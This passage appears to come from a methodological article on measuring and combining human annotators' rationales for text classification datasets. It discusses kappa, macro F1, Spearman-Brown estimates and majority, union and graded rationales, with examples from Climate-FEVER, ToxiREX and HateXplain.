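Suppose kappa between annotators is 0.36. If each annotator's kappa with their own earlier marks is also 0.36, then $P$, the difference between the two kappas, is 0, and none of the disagreement reflects stable views. If the second kappa is instead 0.90, then $P$ is 0.54, and only 0.10 of the gap from perfect agreement comes from variation between occasions.

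Even then, $M$ includes more than error. Someone equally happy with "worst" and "worst movie" may choose differently on different days without making a mistake. $P$ includes habit as well as opinion, because a person who always stops at the adjective will do so again.

The 0.36 figure comes from *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024), which reports it for rationales on Climate-FEVER, a dataset of claims about climate change paired with evidence from Wikipedia. Three annotators marked each token as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neither, according to *climate_fever_rationales*, Brandl's public description of the data. The paper also reports a macro F1 of 0.57, which is the average of the F1 scores for each kind of mark.

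The macro F1 looks better than it is. If annotators use each kind of mark equally often and agree about each equally well, macro F1 over three kinds is

$$\frac{1 + 2\kappa}{3} = \frac{1 + 0.72}{3} = 0.57$$

This matches the reported value, so Brandl and Eberle probably included the "neither" tokens in the average. Random marking would then score 0.33 instead of 0. Token F1, which is used elsewhere for rationales, ignores tokens that both annotators left unmarked, so it would probably be lower. If supporting tokens made up 10% of the text, F1 would be about 0.42.

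Brandl and Eberle also measured intra-annotator agreement, but annotators marked only three texts a second time. In several of ERASER's datasets, kappa varies from text to text with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With that much variation, the 95% interval for a mean of three texts extends about 0.5 either side. Three texts therefore can't reliably show whether annotators agree with themselves almost perfectly or no better than they agree with other people. Fifty texts would narrow the interval to about 0.06 either side.

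The time between rounds also matters. Annotators who mark the same text again after an hour may remember their earlier highlights, which makes $P$ look too large. After a year their opinions may have changed, and a real difference of opinion would then count as momentary variation. Researchers could mix repeated texts with new ones to make them harder to recognise, and use two gaps of different lengths to see whether self-agreement falls with time.

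### Asking whether another answer is also right

Having annotators mark the same text more than once can show that two people consistently mark different things, but researchers have to ask them to find out whether either would reject the other's choice.

In the worked example, two annotators marked 10 and 20 tokens of a 100-token review and had eight in common, for an IoU of 0.36. If the first annotator, on review, accepted ten of the 12 tokens that only the second had marked, and the second accepted both of the first's extra tokens, they would agree that 20 of the 22 tokens marked by either (91%) are relevant and disagree on only two.

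Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) carried out a review of this kind for *ToxiREX*, a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages, although it covered structured judgements about comments, not highlights. Three annotators per language read each comment in its thread and decided whether it was potentially toxic. If it implied something toxic, they chose what they took to be the main implication and answered questions about whom it concerned, whether it compared them with anyone else, whether it was positive, neutral or negative, what kind of claim it made, and when the claim applied.

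On the 46 English comments where all three annotators saw a toxic implication, they agreed poorly on whether the claim was positive, neutral or negative (kappa 0.11) and on the kind of claim (kappa 0.06).

Schouten and colleagues then examined the disagreements in 47 English comments. Annotators first reviewed their own answers alongside those of the other two annotators, corrected their mistakes, and gave a reason for each remaining difference. They called a difference "orthogonal" if the other answer was also correct, "subjective" if they disagreed with the other answer but thought it was based on a valid reading, and "disjunct" if they couldn't reduce the difference to any of the other causes. They settled conflicting classifications by majority vote and discussion.

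The table shows results for three of the eight questions and the range for all eight. Each column adds to the one before it.

| Question | Exact match | After correcting errors | Counting compatible answers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, neutral or negative | 55% | 77% | 79% |
| Kind of claim | 38% | 49% | 72% |
| When it applies | 34% | 38% | 77% |
| Range for all eight questions | 34–82% | 38–100% | 72–100% |

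Annotators can reach similar agreement on two questions for different reasons. Most of the extra agreement on whether a claim was positive, neutral or negative came from correcting mistakes. Annotators had made few mistakes about when the claim applied, but they often accepted each other's answers.

In one of the comments, about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, the writer doubts that God is punishing the country but accuses President Erdoğan of abandoning secularism. One annotator summarised the implication as harm to Muslim Turks, another as bad behaviour by Erdoğan, and the third as bad behaviour by his government. The comment had several implications and each annotator had picked a different one, and they classed the difference as orthogonal. The e-SNLI pair with two separate contradictions allows the same kind of disagreement.

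Agreement looks lower for whole comments. Schouten and colleagues give another set of percentages that appears to take all the answers about a comment together. On that reading, 4% of comments matched exactly. Correcting errors raised the figure to 11%, and also counting compatible answers raised it to 43%.

The review may also make agreement look too high. The 47 comments are those where the annotators had already agreed on the first four questions, including whether there was a toxic implication at all. The annotators could see one another's answers and had to settle conflicts with people they had worked with, so accepting a colleague's answer was easier than rejecting it. The 72% also has no chance level to compare it with, and someone who accepts any answer that isn't absurd will agree with nearly everybody.

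A version for rationales could address the last problem by adding decoys. An annotator would see phrases that another person marked for the same label, mixed with phrases of similar length that nobody marked, and would decide whether each one supports the label. Accepting 80% of the marked phrases would be evidence of agreement only if the annotator accepted far fewer of the decoys, say 10% rather than 75%.

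Annotators may also disagree about whether to accept a given rationale. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five people to rate a model's highlights on 40 posts from HateXplain. One question, answered on a scale from 1 to 5, was whether they would pick similar words to justify the label. The paper reports low agreement overall. The ratings on one post were 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, while those on another were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

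That second post says that girls who join the Boy Scouts had better bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model had highlighted "real" and "women" but not "sandwiches", which is much of what makes the post insulting. One rater may have penalised the omission while another judged only the highlighted words. To learn whether an annotator accepts someone's evidence, researchers should therefore ask about each phrase separately, and ask in another question whether anything is missing.

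### Three annotators or eighteen

Hiring more annotators for each text can show how much of a difference comes from the protocol. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people in each group marked each word of their ten reviews, then correlated the counts between groups. They did this with all 18 people in each group, and also with three drawn at random from each, averaging over 1,000 draws.

Across the six instructions, the correlations were between 0.56 and 0.65 with three people per group, and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 18. The marks from a group of three depend heavily on who is in it. In groups of 18, most individual differences cancel out, so the groups' marks are much more alike even when their instructions differ.

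Some increase was bound to happen, so the useful comparison is with the increase that averaging alone would produce. The Spearman-Brown formula, originally developed for psychological tests, gives a prediction. If two groups of three have a correlation of $r_3$, groups six times as large should have a correlation of

$$r_{18} = \frac{6\,r_3}{1 + 5\,r_3}$$

A correlation of 0.60 would rise to 3.6 / 4, or 0.90. This prediction assumes that both groups have the same tendency to mark each word and differ only because they contain different people. If a new instruction or interface changes which words people tend to mark, adding people won't remove that difference, and the correlation should be lower than predicted.

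| Groups compared | 3 people | 18 people, predicted | 18 people, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six instructions, same interface | 0.56–0.65 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Dragging and clicking, both asked for "words and phrases" | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Dragging with "words and phrases", clicking with "words" | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Clicking with "words and phrases", clicking with "words" | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

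Rewording the instructions added little or no disagreement. The two groups that could only click agreed less with the dragging group, so the interface changed which words people marked. The drop in agreement was much larger for the clicking group that also had to choose "words".

This calculation is rough because it assumes that people depart from their group's tendency independently of one another, and that any three people are as informative as any other three. But some participants marked a third of the text and others only a few words, so it matters a lot which three are grouped together. The observed values for the six instructions are about 0.03 above the predictions, which gives some idea of the error. The 0.03 shortfall in the second row is therefore only suggestive, while the 0.10 shortfall in the third row is harder to attribute to error.

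A correlation is also unaffected by differences in the overall amount of text marked. If one group marked every word half as often as another, their correlation would still be 1. The clicking groups marked less than half as much text as the dragging group, but that alone would not produce the shortfall in correlation. People who could only click must have dropped some words more than others. In "worst movie I have seen", for example, they dropped most of the words after "worst".

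The same formula, run backwards, puts the correlation between two single annotators at 0.30 to 0.38. That is close to the alphas of about 0.3 that Sullivan and colleagues report for these instructions, which is reassuring, since they calculated the two in different ways. Starting from 0.30, the formula also shows how many people a stable set of counts requires:

| People per text | Expected correlation with another group of the same size |
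|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 21 | 0.90 |

Many rationale datasets have three annotators per text or fewer. At this level of agreement, replacing all three people would change the counts considerably.

Stable counts don't mean that people agree. If a new group of 18 read the same review, about nine would probably mark "seen" again, whether half of annotators consistently mark the word and half consistently don't, or each annotator marks it about half the time. Adding annotators gives a better estimate of how often people mark the word, but only repeating the task with the same people would distinguish these two cases.

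### Majority, union and graded rationales

Most datasets end up with one rationale per text, so someone has to combine the annotators' marks. They can take the majority, take the union, or use a graded rationale, which Muscato and colleagues call "soft". A graded rationale gives each token a score, such as the share of annotators who marked it.

On the review that begins "This has to be the worst movie I have seen", the choice between majority and union greatly changes the rationale. For the 18 people who could drag, the majority rationale is "worst movie I have" and "so bad", six of the 63 words. "Seen" is excluded because nine people marked it, one short of a majority. The union is the entire review, since at least one person marked each word.

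Group size affects majority and union rationales in opposite ways. The table shows how likely a word is to be included in each if annotators mark it independently.

| Chance that one person marks the word | In majority of 3 | In majority of 18 | In union of 3 | In union of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% | 14% | 60% |
| 40% | 35% | 13% | 78% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

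A majority vote removes most slips, but it also removes evidence that a sizeable minority would mark, and does so more reliably as the group grows. A union of all highlights keeps that evidence, but also keeps everyone's slips. Because a union can grow with each added annotator, researchers shouldn't compare the length of a union from 18 people with one from three. The average graded score stays at 0.05, 0.40 or 0.90 whatever the size of the group, and a larger group only makes the estimate more precise.

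One of Muscato and colleagues' examples from HateXplain is a post that insults people who support illegal immigration and refugees. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it offensive, so a majority vote discards the third annotator's label.

| Words | Marked by | In majority | In union | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "immigration", "islamic", "progressives", "globalists" | All three | Yes | Yes | 1 |
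| "illegal" | Both who chose "hate speech" | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| "liberal" | One who chose "hate speech" and the one who chose "offensive" | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| "culture", "refugees", "idiot" | The one who chose "offensive" | No | Yes | 0.33 |

The majority rationale is identical to the rationale of one of the annotators who chose "hate speech". It omits "idiot", which is probably the best evidence in the post for the label "offensive". The union keeps the word but mixes the evidence for two labels without showing which words support which label.

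Some researchers discard rationales from annotators with minority labels before combining the rest. Brandl and Eberle used short film-review sentences, each with rationales from about eight people. They kept only the rationales from people whose label matched the dataset's, averaged them and applied a threshold of one half. This avoids mixing evidence for different labels, but it also discards the evidence that persuaded the other annotators.

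Graded scores also lose information, because they don't record which words each annotator marked. In the HateXplain post, one person marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", so each word scores 0.33, but the scores would be the same if three different people had marked one word each. This matters when annotators have different arguments. Suppose half of a group marks "two" and "three" as a contradiction and the other half marks "crossing" and "sit". All four words score 0.5, which could be misread as support for a single four-word argument that nobody gave.

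The Climate-FEVER data has an additional problem because its marks record whether a token supports or contradicts the claim. Brandl describes a numeric version that averages the three annotators' marks, with 1 for supporting, −1 for contradicting and 0 for neither. A token averages 0 if one annotator marks it as supporting, another as contradicting and the third as neither, but also if all three mark it as neither. Separate averages for support and contradiction would distinguish these cases.

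Combining annotators can also make a comparison look better than it should. Suppose a newcomer's marks have a correlation of 0.30 with those of any single annotator. With the average of eight annotators, the correlation would be

$$0.30 \times \sqrt{\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.30}} = 0.48$$

A new annotator tends to agree more with the average of several annotators than with any one of them, because averaging removes some individual variation. Brandl and Eberle found that most of the models they tested matched the combined human rationales better than groups of people had matched each other in an earlier study. Some of that advantage may come from the averaging.

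Muscato and colleagues used HateXplain and HateBRXplain to test whether the way annotators' marks are combined matters for training. In HateBRXplain, two experts marked Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Their rationales agreed more closely than those in HateXplain, with an alpha of 0.62 compared with 0.49. The researchers also trained models on randomly sampled tokens. They present both this sampling and the union of marks as ways to capture variation between annotators.

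The table covers one of the two training methods, which pushes a model's attention towards the tokens in the human rationale. Token F1 measures how well the model's highlights match the human ones after this training.

| Rationale used in training | HateXplain: label accuracy | HateXplain: token F1 | HateBRXplain: label accuracy | HateBRXplain: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.904 | 0.745 |
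| Union | 0.674 | 0.612 | 0.897 | 0.556 |
| Random tokens | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.904 | 0.535 |
| Graded, better of two versions | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.909 | 0.655 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations, which for them include the union and random versions, generally do better. These figures only partly support that conclusion. Graded rationales had the highest token F1 on HateXplain, but the majority version was well ahead on HateBRXplain. On HateXplain, random tokens scored higher than the union and only slightly below the majority version. If the researchers sampled those tokens from the whole post, token F1 on that dataset hardly depends on what the annotators marked.

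The graded results also depend on the training formula. The other version of graded training had a token F1 of only 0.474 on HateXplain and 0.322 on HateBRXplain. The gap between the two graded versions is larger than the gap between any two rows in the same dataset. The graded models were also trained on graded labels, so any gain could have come from the labels instead of the rationales. The experiments used a single random seed, so small differences are hard to distinguish from chance.

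A model's accuracy wouldn't show which way of combining their marks represents the annotators best. A majority rationale can train a good classifier because it leaves out unusual evidence, but that omission also makes it a poor record of why people chose their labels. Researchers who publish each annotator's marks can calculate a majority, union or average later, but nobody can recover the individual marks from these combinations.
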